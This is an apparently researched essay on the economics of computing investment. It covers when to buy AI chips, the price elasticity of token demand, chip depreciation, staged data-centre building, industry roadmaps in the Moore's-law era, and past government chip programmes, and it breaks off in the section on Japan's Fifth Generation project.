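The same money will probably buy a firm more computing next year than it does today. Whether the firm should wait to buy chips depends on how fast prices fall, how much it would earn from the chips in the meantime, and how much it would lose if its forecast were wrong.

### Buying now or waiting

Suppose a calculation would take ten years on the best computer a firm can afford today, and the speed a dollar buys doubles every two years. The firm can wait, spend the same money on a faster computer and still finish earlier. If the job takes N years on today's hardware, the doubling time is D years and the firm waits s years, the number of years until it finishes is

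s + N × 2^(−s/D)

Each extra month of waiting delays the start by a month but also shortens the run. The two effects balance when the run on the new computer takes D/ln 2 years, which is 2.9 years if D is 2. If the job would take less than that on today's hardware, the firm should start at once. For a longer job, the best wait is

(D/ln 2) × ln(N × ln 2 / D)

For the ten-year job, the firm finishes soonest if it waits 3.6 years before buying a computer. The new computer is then about 3.5 times as fast, so the run takes 2.9 years and the firm finishes after 6.5 years instead of ten.

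Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues (1999) derived these formulas in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, a light-hearted paper from an Arizona observatory. They used a doubling time of 18 months, which puts the threshold at 26 months. Waiting saves little time just above the threshold. In their example, a 41-month job finishes only about three months earlier if the buyer first waits a year.

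The price-performance of AI chips doubles every 2.6 years, so their threshold is 3.8 years. Few firms have a single calculation that long. Waiting is also risky. *Simulations* (2012), which presents its own version of the calculation, warns that Moore's law is an extrapolation that will fail at some point. If progress stopped just as the firm began its 3.6-year wait, the ten-year job would take 13.6 years.

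### What the calculation omits

The formula assumes that the firm buys one computer and keeps it. A firm that rents computing can start at once and keep moving the job to newer machines. If rental prices fall as fast as chip prices, a firm paying a constant yearly rent finishes the ten-year job in 4.3 years.

Most AI chips serve customers, so they bring in revenue from the first day. Price-performance improves by 30 per cent a year, so the same computing costs 23 per cent less after a year. Leaving interest aside, the firm should wait only if the chips' first-year earnings, after running costs, would be less than 23 per cent of their price. A shortage further weakens the case for waiting, since higher prices reduce the saving.

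A rival who starts now may also win customers who stay. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI discounted two of its models for under three weeks. OpenRouter, a service through which developers buy access to many companies' models, reports in *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* that nearly a third of the users who tried a discounted model kept using it. That is a substantial share, because OpenRouter's users can switch models easily. But most of those who tried a discounted model did not keep using it, so an early lead in customers is worth less than it first appears.

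Staff also learn by doing, and they miss that experience while the firm waits for better chips. But a small pilot project can give them most of it, so the need to learn is a reason to start small rather than buy everything now.

Waiting also works only if other buyers don't wait too, because improvements in computing respond to demand, as the economist Kling notes, citing the researcher Ilkka Tuomi.

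### How revenue responds to falling prices

A firm that sells computing has to ask whether customers will buy enough extra to make up for lower prices. The price elasticity of demand is the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by one per cent. If the price halves and the elasticity is ε, the quantity grows by a factor of 2^ε, and revenue changes by a factor of

2^(ε − 1)

Each time the price halves, revenue falls to 0.87 of its previous level if the price elasticity of demand is 0.8, and rises to 1.15 times that level if it is 1.2. After ten halvings, or twenty years at one every two years, revenue has fallen to a quarter of its original level in the first case and quadrupled in the second.

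The economist John Quiggin (2005), in *Elasticity and progress*, used this to judge how Moore's law would affect the whole economy. If the elasticity stays below one, computing eventually becomes almost free and stops contributing to growth. If it is above one, computing makes up a rising share of the economy, and growth in that share speeds up to the pace of Moore's law. Computing's share stays constant and ordinary growth continues only if the elasticity is very close to one, a condition Quiggin called a knife-edge.

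Quiggin gave communications as his example of a sector that computing took over. He put progress there at 4 or 5 per cent a year before about 1990 and 70 per cent after. He supported the later figure with the move from 2,400-baud modems to megabit broadband in 15 years. A rise to one megabit per second works out at nearer 50 per cent a year, which is still far faster than the rate before 1990.

It would be odd if the elasticity were one by chance. In *Singularity draft review* (2005), a review of Kurzweil's book, Quiggin suggested that the reason may be that many problems resemble weather forecasting, where steady improvement needs exponentially more computing. He conceded to a reader that his mathematical explanation was wrong, but Thompson, Ge and Manso found the pattern in weather prediction and oil exploration as well as in chess in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*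 (2022).

Demand for computing can have a price elasticity of exactly one if every doubling is worth the same amount to the buyer. Suppose a buyer gains 100 × ln Q dollars from Q units of computing, so that each doubling is worth about 69 dollars. One more unit is then worth about 100/Q dollars, and the buyer keeps buying until this falls to the price. The buyer therefore always spends 100 dollars, and buys twice as much if the price halves.

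In the model, the pattern could also break if another doubling of performance lets an AI replace a whole worker, since that doubling is worth much more than the one before and spending rises. It could break too if the AI is already good enough for the job, because the next doubling is then worth nothing.

*The singularity and the knife-edge* (John Q, 2005) was the first draft of Quiggin's review. A reader objected that computing had spread from a few government machines in the 1940s to cars and phones, so the elasticity must exceed one. By then, Quiggin had moved his estimate from "very close to one" to a bit greater than one. The reader was right that it exceeded one, but computers spread partly because of rising incomes and new inventions, not just falling prices, so their spread can't show how far above one the elasticity was.

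### Whether AI demand is keeping up

Investors who expect cheaper AI to bring in more money often cite the Jevons paradox. In 1865 the English economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines would raise Britain's coal consumption, because people would find new uses for cheaper power. For AI companies to bring in more money, total spending on AI has to rise along with consumption. Price cuts alone will cause that only if the price elasticity of demand is above one.

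Over longer periods, spending has risen. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the price of a token had fallen more than 90 per cent since 2023, while spending on language models had doubled since late 2025. These figures cover different periods, so they do not give an elasticity. Tunguz (2026), in *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?*, found in records from Ramp, a corporate card provider, that businesses used 11.1 times as many tokens as before and spent 4.7 times as much. That implies a price fall of 58 per cent, although Tunguz gives 43, and an elasticity of at least 2.8. But the models also improved, and buyers would have wanted more tokens even at the old price, so the true elasticity was lower.

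Growth in spending then nearly stopped. UA.News' *Spending on AI tokens rose only 1.5% in August–September* reports that token spending on Ramp rose 42 per cent in July 2026 but only 1.5 per cent across August and September. Ramp's co-chief executive, Eric Glyman, said the Jevons paradox "broke". Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026) relays Ramp's figures for October, when spending was 1.65 per cent above September's and the average price per token fell 21 per cent. If both changes cover the same month, businesses bought about 29 per cent more tokens, and the elasticity was 1.07.

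Other sources also put it near one:

- UDN's *難怪Anthropic本周跌破發行價* (2026), a Taiwanese report based on MarketWatch, gives an elasticity on OpenRouter that fell from 5.5 to 1.6 in the third quarter and to 1.2 in the fourth. Kedrosky (2026), in *Chart of the Day*, describes OpenRouter's elasticity as falling ever closer to zero, but at 1.2 a price cut still raises revenue.
- Dubach (2026), in *Jevons Paradox in AI*, finds that the number of tokens and their price change at about the same speed, so that cheaper tokens alone do not increase revenue.
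- Lisk (2026), in a study of demand on OpenRouter, estimated an average elasticity of 0.78 for groups of similar models. Some of the response to a price cut comes from customers of rival products, so the figure for the whole market could be lower still.

Lisk's data cover only 27 weeks, and firms need longer to find new uses for cheap AI. One seller's figures can also be misleading. Use of the two OpenAI models discounted in the summer rose 5.6-fold and 13.8-fold, but OpenRouter found that most of the gain in market share came from other companies.

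Glyman and Ramp's economist Ara Kharazian disagree about the cause of the slowdown. In Freedom Bunker's *It's Very Clear In The Data* (2026), Glyman suggests that models are already good enough for much of the work businesses give them, though a new generation of models might change this. Kharazian blames price competition and companies' efforts to control costs by setting budgets and sending easy requests to cheaper models. Ramp also found that Sunday's share of weekly token use fell in a year from 9.8 to 6.3 per cent, about the same as its share of ordinary card payments. Agents working around the clock would have raised Sunday's share of token use, so demand still depends largely on employees' working hours.

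Quiggin (2026), in *The singularity and the knife-edge*, considers it slightly more likely that AI will transform a few fields, such as coding and mathematics, and leave others largely alone, in which case most of the money invested in the data-centre boom would be lost. He adds that nobody can tell for sure, and that a few months of flat spending can't show which will happen. A seller should therefore calculate both cases. Kedrosky estimates that token prices fall 13-fold a year, which would multiply revenue by 0.6 if the elasticity of demand is 0.8 and by 1.7 if it is 1.2.

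### How quickly chips lose their value

Owners of old chips compete with owners of new ones, so the rent they can charge for a unit of computing falls as price-performance improves. If price-performance improves by 30 per cent a year, a chip earns 23 per cent less rent each year, and 69 per cent of its rent over six years comes in the first three. If price-performance doubled every year, that share would be 89 per cent.

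Accountants usually spread the cost of a chip evenly over its service life, so with a six-year life they record half the cost in the first three years. Profits then look too high at first and too low later. Alphabet, Google's parent company, assumes a life of about six years for its servers and networking equipment. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) quotes the company's statement that this equipment made up about 65 per cent of its investment in technical infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or roughly 33 billion dollars. That quarter's purchases cost 5.6 billion dollars a year if the equipment lasts six years and 11 billion if it lasts three.

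A chip that still works after six years may not be worth running. Where electricity is scarce, the owner may earn more by using the power for a newer chip. A shortage of new chips can keep old ones worth running, because customers go on renting them. *Jevons or Bust*, an article from the venture capital firm a16z, describes the pessimists' comparison with shale oil wells, which produced a lot of cash early but whose cash flows had begun to stagnate by the third year. The comparison is right about the speed of the decline, but how much a chip earns before its decline depends on demand.

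### Building in stages or leasing

A firm that is unsure about demand can pay for the right to decide later. Economists call this a real option.

Suppose a data centre costs 100 million dollars and will earn 160 million over its life if demand is strong, but only 50 million if demand is weak. The firm will find out which after a year. It could build half the site now and the rest later, but each half would then cost 55 million. With strong demand, the first half earns 80 million and the second, which starts a year late, earns 70 million. With weak demand, the first half earns 40 million and the firm doesn't build the second. The firm could also lease the whole site for a year with the right to renew. Leasing is expensive, so the firm makes a profit of only 20 million if demand is strong, but if demand is weak it leaves after a year and loses 3 million.

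| Profit in millions of dollars | Strong demand | Weak demand | Average at even odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Build everything now | +60 | −50 | +5 |
| Build half, then decide | +40 | −15 | +12.5 |
| Lease, then decide | +20 | −3 | +8.5 |

If the odds of strong demand are even, the firm should build in stages. It should build everything now if it puts the chance of strong demand above 64 per cent, and lease if it puts the chance below 37.5 per cent.

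The right to expand has value only if the firm can use it. If chips are so scarce that the firm can't equip the second half, its profit under strong demand falls from 40 million to 25 million, and the average profit from building in stages drops to 5 million, no better than building everything at once. The firm therefore needs to reserve whatever takes longest to get. Land, buildings and power connections take years to arrange but keep their value, since Alphabet expects its data centres to last between seven and forty years. Chips lose value fastest, so the firm should order them as late as suppliers allow.

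### AI developers and cloud companies

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta have mostly chosen to build everything now. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times, puts their capital spending at $207 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $113 billion a year earlier. Fitzgerald, who also counts Amazon's finance leases, gives $210 billion for the quarter and $720 to $740 billion for all of 2026.

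Customers are buying much of this capacity. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card for the AI boom* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Google's cloud revenue more than doubled in a year and Microsoft's Azure grew 48 per cent. It also quotes Microsoft's finance chief as saying that demand still exceeds supply. But spending has grown faster than the cash coming in. The four companies' free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, fell from 209 billion dollars to 62 billion over twelve months, and in the third quarter only Microsoft's was positive.

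They are borrowing to fill the gap. With Oracle, they issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). Alphabet has $924 billion of future purchase commitments, equal to about 1.8 years of its revenue. If demand stopped growing, Alphabet would still owe this money while its existing chips lost value.

Some companies have kept more flexibility. Meta owns only 20 per cent of two data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas, which are expected to cost 41 billion dollars, and will lease the finished sites. Microsoft rents computing from smaller cloud companies, although some of them were late to deliver in the third quarter. UDN's *微軟資本支出低於預期* (2026) reports that 75 per cent of Microsoft's capital spending now goes to short-lived equipment such as chips, up from 50 per cent a year earlier. Such equipment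 brings in revenue sooner, but Microsoft has less time to earn back its cost.

Cloud companies would gain if hardware stopped improving while the other trends continued, because their old chips would stay competitive for longer. Faster hardware progress would hurt them unless it also brought in enough new customers. It would be worse for them if AI stopped improving, since customers could do the same work each year with fewer or cheaper chips and would have no new abilities to pay for.

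AI developers depend even more on better models. Anthropic billed $13.1 billion of its $16.3 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026 by use, mostly by the token. OpenAI told investors that its revenue would triple from $35 billion in 2026 to $105 billion in 2027. If token prices fall another 13-fold, OpenAI will have to sell 39 times as many tokens to triple the revenue it earns from them. It lost about $13.5 billion on operations in the third quarter, including share-based pay, compared with Anthropic's $567 million, so it is less able to withstand a disappointing year. Developers commit to computing so far ahead because, if AI progress sped up, those with too little would lose customers to rivals that had bought more.

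### Chip makers

Nvidia reported revenue of 115.8 billion dollars for the quarter that ended in October 2026, including 107.6 billion from data centres. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026), Nvidia has promised to buy 390 billion dollars of supplies and manufacturing capacity, up from 279 billion three months earlier. It expects 203 billion of that to fall in the financial year that starts in January 2027.

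Nvidia keeps about 75 cents of each dollar of sales as gross profit, so its current sales need roughly 117 billion dollars of supplies a year. If sales stopped growing, it could be left with up to 86 billion dollars of surplus supplies in that year, equal to about four months' profit at the current rate. A sharp fall in sales would cost much more.

The commitments still make sense for a company with such high margins. Each dollar of supplies lets Nvidia sell about four dollars' worth of chips, so ordering a dollar too little costs it about three dollars of gross profit, while ordering a dollar too much costs it at most one. It should therefore order enough to have about a 75% chance of meeting demand. A chip maker with a 50% gross margin should order only enough for a 50% chance.

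If AI progress sped up, a chip maker without reserved supplies would lose sales to one that had them. If hardware progress sped up, the chip maker with the best new design would benefit, because customers would replace their chips sooner, and the others would be left with stock nobody wanted.

### Firms that only use AI

Most firms have little at stake so far. The median company on Ramp spends 12 to 15 dollars per employee per month on AI, so one with 100 staff spends at most 18,000 dollars a year. Companies in the top tenth spend 600 to 1,000 dollars per employee per month. The top 1 per cent of companies account for 80 per cent of token spending, which is a risk for the sellers. If these companies cut their spending by a fifth, the rest would have to spend 80 per cent more to make up for it.

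AI adoption has spread faster than evidence of its returns. In October 2026, 44.8 per cent of firms on Ramp were paying Anthropic, up from 16.6 per cent a year earlier, while OpenAI's share stayed at 40.6 per cent. Firms clearly find AI worth trying, but these figures do not measure how much it earns them, and experienced programmers in one 2025 experiment became less productive with it. Each firm therefore has to measure the return from using AI on its own jobs.

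A firm that only uses AI should avoid long contracts at fixed prices. If the price of a given level of performance halves every year, three years of steady use costs 1.75 times the first year's bill at market prices, but three times that bill at a fixed price. The seller would have to offer a discount of 42 per cent to make the contract worthwhile. If the price fell ninefold a year, the slowest rate Epoch AI has measured, the discount would have to be 63 per cent.

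If AI progress stopped, such a firm would lose little more than its subscriptions and the time spent training staff, provided it had kept people who could do the work. If progress sped up, its largest losses would come from long commitments to the old way of working. If the firm with the two-year contract for office staff sees a 40 per cent chance that AI will improve soon enough to save it 500,000 dollars on the contract, it should pay up to 200,000 dollars for the right to reduce staff early.

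## How an industry can plan to a shared schedule

Firms that buy chips can take the industry's pace as given, but the firms that make chips have to achieve that pace, and they depend on one another to do so. A new generation of chips needs new lithography machines, new materials, a new factory and customers with a use for the chips, all of which take years to prepare. If everyone expects the new generation on the same date and prepares for it, it is more likely to arrive then, which makes the forecast partly self-fulfilling.

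### Why a shared date helps

Suppose a chip maker is planning a factory, and a supplier is developing the machine the factory needs. Each can aim to be ready in two years or three. Early chips sell for more, so each firm earns 50 million dollars if both are ready in year two and 30 million if both are ready in year three. If only one is ready in year two, its equipment sits idle for a year and it loses 10 million, while the late firm still earns 30 million.

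Both firms would earn the most if both were ready in year two. But if the supplier thinks the chip maker has only an even chance of being ready by then, it can expect 20 million from aiming for year two and a certain 30 million from aiming for year three, so it delays. A chip maker with the same doubts also delays. Aiming for year two is worthwhile only if each firm thinks the other has more than a two-thirds chance of being ready. A date that both have publicly accepted can raise their confidence above that level, even if the technology stays the same.

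A real factory needs many suppliers. If there are ten, and each independently has a 95 per cent chance of being ready, all ten will be ready only about 60 per cent of the time, so the chip maker should delay. A schedule therefore has to cover every supplier, and it is especially useful for finding the one most likely to be late.

If a rival will be ready in year two, the chip maker might earn only 5 million by waiting, because customers will have gone elsewhere. It should then aim for year two if it thinks its supplier has more than a 25 per cent chance of being ready.

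A slow schedule can also be self-fulfilling, since nobody gains by being ready alone. In the two-firm example, a fall in confidence from 70 to 65 per cent is enough to make both firms delay. A trend that depends on shared expectations can therefore break suddenly, with little warning in the past data.

### Who set the pace of Moore's law

Lécuyer (2020) argues in *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* that Moore designed his law as a tool to drive innovation, sell chips and outcompete other firms. Intel could keep pace with the law only if other companies developed the materials and machines for making ever smaller circuits, so Moore and his closest associates promoted the law throughout the industry. They later established the industry's roadmaps, which are published schedules of technical targets. In Lécuyer's account, these efforts helped Intel dominate the industry until the mid-2010s.

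Chip makers once depended less on outside suppliers. Schaller reports that Moore recalled Fairchild building its own furnaces in the early days. A technician who made parts for Fairchild at home did so well that he left and founded one of the first equipment companies. By the 1990s chip makers bought nearly all their equipment, so a firm could no longer set its schedule alone.

Moore remembered the early history differently. In a 2005 interview he said of his 1975 forecast, "I don't think anybody was planning their business around it." He was speaking thirty years later about a single forecast, so the remark does not establish how Intel used the law in the 1980s and 1990s. By 1996 he was calling the law "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because firms knew they would fall behind if they did not keep up with it. The two accounts are consistent if the law began as an observation and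 later became a planning tool. That would support Lécuyer's account of the roadmaps but not his account of Moore's original purpose.

Competition from Japan may also explain the steady pace. In the 1970s a few American firms made most memory chips, and if they were late, the whole generation was late. Then Japanese firms, which had caught up with the help of a government research programme, brought out 64-kilobit memory chips almost two years before most American firms. The Americans had lost time trying new techniques that would also serve the following generation, while the Japanese had improved their previous design. By 1983 Japanese firms controlled three-quarters of the world market for DRAM.

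The cost of making a memory chip falls quickly as production grows, so the first firms to market could cut their prices before the others had started. A firm that was late lost the market for that generation of chips, and a firm that tried to leap ahead risked being late. This pressure could keep the industry on schedule even if nobody believed in Moore's law. But competition only hurts firms that are slower than their rivals. Makers of lithography machines also had to know what their customers would need in six years, and the roadmaps were meant to provide that information.

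### How the roadmaps worked

*Introduction to Technology Roadmapping* (Garcia, 1997) describes a roadmap as a cooperative plan with three parts: an industry's common targets, the alternative technologies and milestones for reaching them, and a common path for research. SEMATECH, a research consortium of American chip makers, held the industry's first roadmap workshops in 1987 and 1988. In 1991 a federal advisory committee brought together nearly 100 people to ask whether the industry could advance an extra generation by 2000. *International Technology Roadmaps* (Spencer and Seidel, 2004) reports that people generally thought this was technically possible but doubted that it was worth the money.

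The committee then asked the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chip makers' trade body, to take over. Moore chaired the association's technology committee and led a three-day workshop in Texas in November 1992 with about 200 people from companies, universities and government. Moore's role supports Lécuyer's account, although the federal committee and SEMATECH had started the work before him.

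The participants split into 11 groups covering subjects such as lithography, packaging and factory design. Each group revised a draft before the workshop, and the groups then met separately and together until they agreed. They set targets for five further generations of chips up to 2007, including the size of the smallest features and the cost of processing each square centimetre of silicon. They also divided up that cost, allotting 35 per cent to lithography, so a supplier could see how much its machines might add to the price of a chip.

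The workshop also found that the industry was investing too little in design, testing and packaging compared with manufacturing. SEMATECH responded by starting work on these three areas in 1993. A chip maker looking only at its own factory could easily have missed the imbalance.

The industry could agree on a target without agreeing on a method. In the late 1980s, planners considered X-rays for printing features of 0.35 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre). The industry did not decide until 1994 to use an improved version of its existing optical method instead. A supplier that had trusted the roadmap's sizes would have done well unless it had bet everything on X-rays.

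The tables in later editions used colours to show how close manufacturers were to meeting each target. White meant that they already had a solution, yellow meant that they knew of one, and red meant that nobody knew how to meet the target in production. Engineers used the name "red brick wall" for the point where a table turned mostly red. Researchers used the colours to focus on the problems most likely to hold up the rest of the industry.

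American editions followed in 1994 and 1997. From 1999 the industry associations of the United States, Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan published an international roadmap every two years, with updates in between. Spencer and Seidel put the cost of the early American roadmap at about a million dollars a year, a tiny sum for an industry with more than 135 billion dollars in annual sales. They also conceded that a roadmap is out of date as soon as it is written.

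The 1994 edition assumed that Moore's law would hold for another 15 years. Many experts objected, but Spencer and Seidel report that the group kept the assumption because it could not agree on how the trend would slow. The published dates were therefore a default that everyone could accept rather than the participants' best estimate. A planner who used them as a forecast would not have known how uncertain they were.

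### Whether the roadmaps sped up progress

The 1994 roadmap allowed three years for each generation, the historical pace. *Economic Impacts of International R&D Coordination* (Flamm, 2009) reports that the 0.25-micrometre generation arrived a year early, and that the 1997 roadmap then adopted a two-year interval. The table compares the 1994 roadmap's dates with those of a two-year schedule that starts from the early arrival.

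| Smallest feature (micrometres) | Date in the 1994 roadmap | Date at two-year intervals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 1998 | 1997 |
| 0.18 | 2001 | 1999 |
| 0.13 | 2004 | 2001 |
| 0.10 | 2007 | 2003 |
| 0.07 | 2010 | 2005 |

If each generation doubles the density of a chip, density grows about three times as much over ten years when generations arrive every two years as when they arrive every three. Planners who relied on the official 1994 schedule would have been five years late for its last generation.

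SEMATECH made the shorter interval an explicit goal in 1992, and the industry then achieved it, which is reasonable evidence that coordination helped. But Flamm also credits growing global competition, and there was no second chip industry without a roadmap to compare with. Firms also beat the 1994 roadmap's schedule before the 1997 edition adopted the faster pace, so the roadmap followed the acceleration at least as much as it caused it.

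Flamm's price data are consistent with faster progress. Adjusted for quality, microprocessor prices fell by 40 per cent a year from 1991 to 1995 and by 62 per cent a year from 1995 to 1999. DRAM memory prices fell by 8 and 53 per cent a year over the same periods. The change in memory prices probably exaggerates the technical progress, because makers had built too many factories by the late 1990s and had to sell cheaply.

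Once the faster pace had started, firms found it hard to abandon. Each generation required expensive research and new factories, and some people in the industry repeatedly called for longer intervals between generations to improve profits. But Flamm explains that no firm could safely slow down while its rivals might continue.

### Why the international roadmap ended

The last international edition came out in 2016. Around the turn of the century, roughly twenty companies made the most advanced chips, but by 2016 only four did: Intel, Samsung, TSMC and GlobalFoundries. Four companies can talk to their suppliers directly, and each had good reason to keep its plans secret. A single list of transistor targets also no longer suited all their customers, because phones need to save battery power and data centres need fast links between chips.

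The engineering society IEEE took over the work with the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems, which derives chip requirements from what different kinds of computers need. The roadmap still gives researchers and suppliers a common view of technical problems. But the few leading manufacturers now set their own release dates, so a planner has to follow each firm's schedule as well.

### Intel's missed target

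Intel introduced its 14-nanometre process in 2014 and planned to have the next one, called 10-nanometre, ready in 2016. In July 2015 it moved the date to the second half of 2017, and it did not sell the new chips in large numbers until 2019. By then TSMC was already mass-producing chips of comparable density. Intel had planned to fit 2.7 times as many transistors into the same area, instead of the usual twice as many, and attempted this without EUV lithography.

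Intel's 2016 date gave its engineers a target but did not indicate how likely they were to meet it. A computer maker that designed its products around that date had to wait three years or choose another chip. A bad technical choice delayed Intel despite the shared schedule, and the rest of the industry went ahead without the company.

Targets can also be too slow or too fast. The 1994 roadmap was too slow, perhaps because every firm wanted a date it could beat. A seller's schedule is more likely to be too fast, since an early date persuades customers to wait for its product. A buyer can correct for this by checking the seller's record. If a supplier has met half of its past dates, missed a third by one year and missed a sixth by three years, the buyer should expect an average delay of ten months and have a substitute ready in case the delay is three years.

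### Whether the trend was only self-fulfilling

Carver Mead, the physicist whose calculations in the early 1970s showed that transistors could shrink much further, said Moore's law is "about human belief". He thought the forecast let engineers believe in further progress, and that they then did the work to achieve it. Software companies had similar expectations. Schaller reports that Microsoft Word grew from 27,000 lines of code in 1982 to about 2 million in the mid-1990s. Its programmers could assume that customers would soon have faster computers, and the larger programs gave customers a reason to buy them. Schaller considered this feedback plausible but unproven.

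Belief alone cannot explain the trend. Computer scientists who attribute exponential growth to chips, systems and users together argue that the same belief would not produce such growth in most technologies. Carmakers could agree on a schedule for a car that travels 1,600 miles on a gallon of petrol, about six doublings beyond the most efficient cars, but they would still have no way to build it. Chip makers could meet their schedule because they knew how to keep shrinking transistors.

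The roadmaps provide a good test of planning to a shared schedule. The 2001 international edition projected that the fastest circuits on a chip would run at more than 11 billion cycles per second by 2010. Clock speeds stayed below a third of that, while transistor counts continued to rise. The same firms had planned for both targets with the same incentives, but heat kept clock speeds from reaching theirs.

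Steady growth also seems possible without a shared forecast. The number of components per chip was already doubling before Moore published his forecast, and many of the technologies that Farmer and Lafond studied improved steadily without any comparable roadmap. A shared schedule can probably make progress faster and more regular when the technology allows it. An industry's commitment to a target is therefore some evidence that the target is attainable, but if ten firms all take their dates from the same roadmap, their agreement is little better than one forecast.

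### Schedules for AI chips and data centres

AI chip makers now publish schedules of their own. In 2024, Nvidia switched from releasing a new generation about every two years to releasing one every year. In March 2025 it announced its plans through 2028: Blackwell Ultra in 2025, Vera Rubin in 2026, Rubin Ultra in 2027 and Feynman in 2028. It met the date for Vera Rubin, which was bringing in revenue by October 2026. AMD also plans yearly releases.

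These schedules partly replace the old roadmaps. Memory makers can see which type of memory the next chip needs. Nvidia also announced that a rack of Rubin Ultra chips would draw 600 kilowatts, which gave data centre builders about two years' notice to plan the power supply and cooling. But a schedule from one seller lists products without showing which technical problems remain unsolved. A yearly release also does not imply a yearly doubling, so a planner should take the growth rate from measured performance and use the schedule only for timing.

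Firms now do much of this coordination through financial commitments. In the two-firm example, suppose the chip maker promises the supplier 40 million dollars if the factory is late. The supplier then earns 30 million even in the bad case, as much as it would by waiting, so it can aim for year two no matter how much it doubts the chip maker. The chip maker pays nothing if it meets its own deadline. Nvidia's supply commitments and ASML's down payments similarly move the risk to the firm that wants the capacity.

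The coordination is still incomplete, as the shortage of ASML's lithography machines shows. With a public roadmap, the industry might have anticipated the shortage, but only if buyers had foreseen their own demand and been willing to reveal it.

AI developers' scaling plans also create expectations. In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced plans to invest 500 billion dollars in American data centres over four years. Such an announcement encourages power companies and chip makers to expand, which makes the plan easier to carry out. Scaling laws play a role like that of Mead's calculations by giving developers a reason to expect that a larger training run will produce a better model.

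The comparison with Moore's law is limited because the developers' plans mostly set an input, training compute. Enough spending can make a compute forecast come true, at least while suppliers keep up, but it doesn't guarantee that the resulting models will do useful work or that customers will pay for them. The plans also depend on a few buyers. If one of them cut its orders, suppliers would have reason to doubt the others and delay their own expansion, as in the two-firm example.

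### What competition law allows

Competition authorities are normally suspicious of rivals that agree on when to introduce a new technology. Flamm explains that the roadmaps flourished under the National Cooperative Research Act of 1984, an American law that gave registered research consortia limited protection. The law requires courts to weigh the benefits of joint research against any harm to competition. If a registered venture still loses a private lawsuit, it generally pays actual damages instead of triple damages.

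Under that law, AI chip makers could probably write a joint roadmap of technical targets and unsolved problems. The law would not protect them if they exchanged prices and sales figures that the research did not require. A company may usually publish its own schedule, and ordinary supply contracts such as Nvidia's need no special protection.

An agreement to go more slowly carries much more legal risk. If chip makers had answered the calls for longer intervals by jointly delaying the next generation to raise profits, they would have limited competition at their customers' expense. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW 875 million euros for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required.

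A safety motive may not protect an agreement between competitors from antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding was necessary for public safety. AI developers who wanted to agree on a slower pace for safety reasons would therefore face less legal risk if a government required the limit or exempted the agreement.

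## What a state can do

A government can set one pace for every AI developer in its territory, something competing firms cannot safely agree on. It can also fund research, build power lines and restrict exports. Most of these measures take years to work, so officials must base them on forecasts. Governments have planned around computing trends before, and three programmes from the 1970s to the 1990s give some evidence of what works.

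### Three past programmes

| | VLSI project (Japan) | Fifth Generation project (Japan) | SEMATECH (United States) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Years | 1976–1980 | 1982–1992 | From 1987, with federal money until fiscal 1996 |
| Aim | Finer chips, for computers to match IBM's | Computers that reason from stored knowledge | Better American chip manufacturing |
| Budget | About 73 billion yen, 29 billion of it from the state | 54 billion yen (417 million dollars) | About 200 million dollars a year, half of it federal |
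| Method | A joint laboratory for five rival computer makers | A new institute with about 100 young engineers | Shared projects for 14 chip makers, later mostly grants to equipment makers |
| Result | Japan's share of the world chip market rose from 28 per cent (1975) to 52 per cent (1988) | Working prototypes but no commercial success | American chip makers recovered, and members kept paying after the subsidy ended |

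VLSI stands for very-large-scale integration, which means packing very many components onto one chip. The five firms could share a laboratory because they limited it to problems on which they did not compete, mainly how to make finer patterns on silicon. It was on the premises of NEC, one of the five. Sigurdson (2004) reports in *VLSI Revisited* that the laboratory had its own entrance and dining room so that NEC would not benefit from being close.

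The budget in the table comes from METI, Japan's industry ministry. Sigurdson also puts public funding at about 30 billion yen, but he says the companies paid the same amount, 14 billion less than METI's figures imply. METI also says that products using the project's results brought in more than 2.2 trillion yen over five years. That is 30 times the project's cost, but this counts sales rather than profit, and the firms would have sold many chips without the project.

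The planners correctly expected chip features to keep shrinking, but they wrongly thought chip makers would need electron beams to draw circuits in the 1980s. Optical lithography kept improving instead. The planners were also partly wrong about the product, since the project was meant to help Japan build large computers but its success came in memory chips that anyone could buy. Some company insiders said that only the makers of chip-making equipment benefited and that the researchers had little support from their firms' business departments.

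The Fifth Generation project had no trend to follow. *Aim of the Project*, a statement by ICOT, the institute that ran the project, proposed that drawing logical conclusions from a store of knowledge would be the core of future computing. The engineers therefore built specialized machines for logic programming, in which the programmer writes facts and rules and the computer works out what follows. The budget and staff figures in the table come from Ishikawa's *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (1993).

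Outside evaluators liked the results. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, praised the use of logic as a single framework for designing both machines and software, and the large speed gains from running many processors at once. Treleaven, in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, considered the shared plan the most valuable part. Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, responded to complaints about the lack of commercial products by saying that the goal had always been basic research for the international community.

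That defence is fair as far as products go, but the project also bet on machine intelligence built from knowledge written down as rules, and current AI systems learn from data instead. The special hardware also had to compete with ordinary computers, which were improving quickly. If a special machine starts out ten times as fast as an ordinary one and ordinary speeds double every eighteen months, the advantage is gone in five years, half the length of the project.

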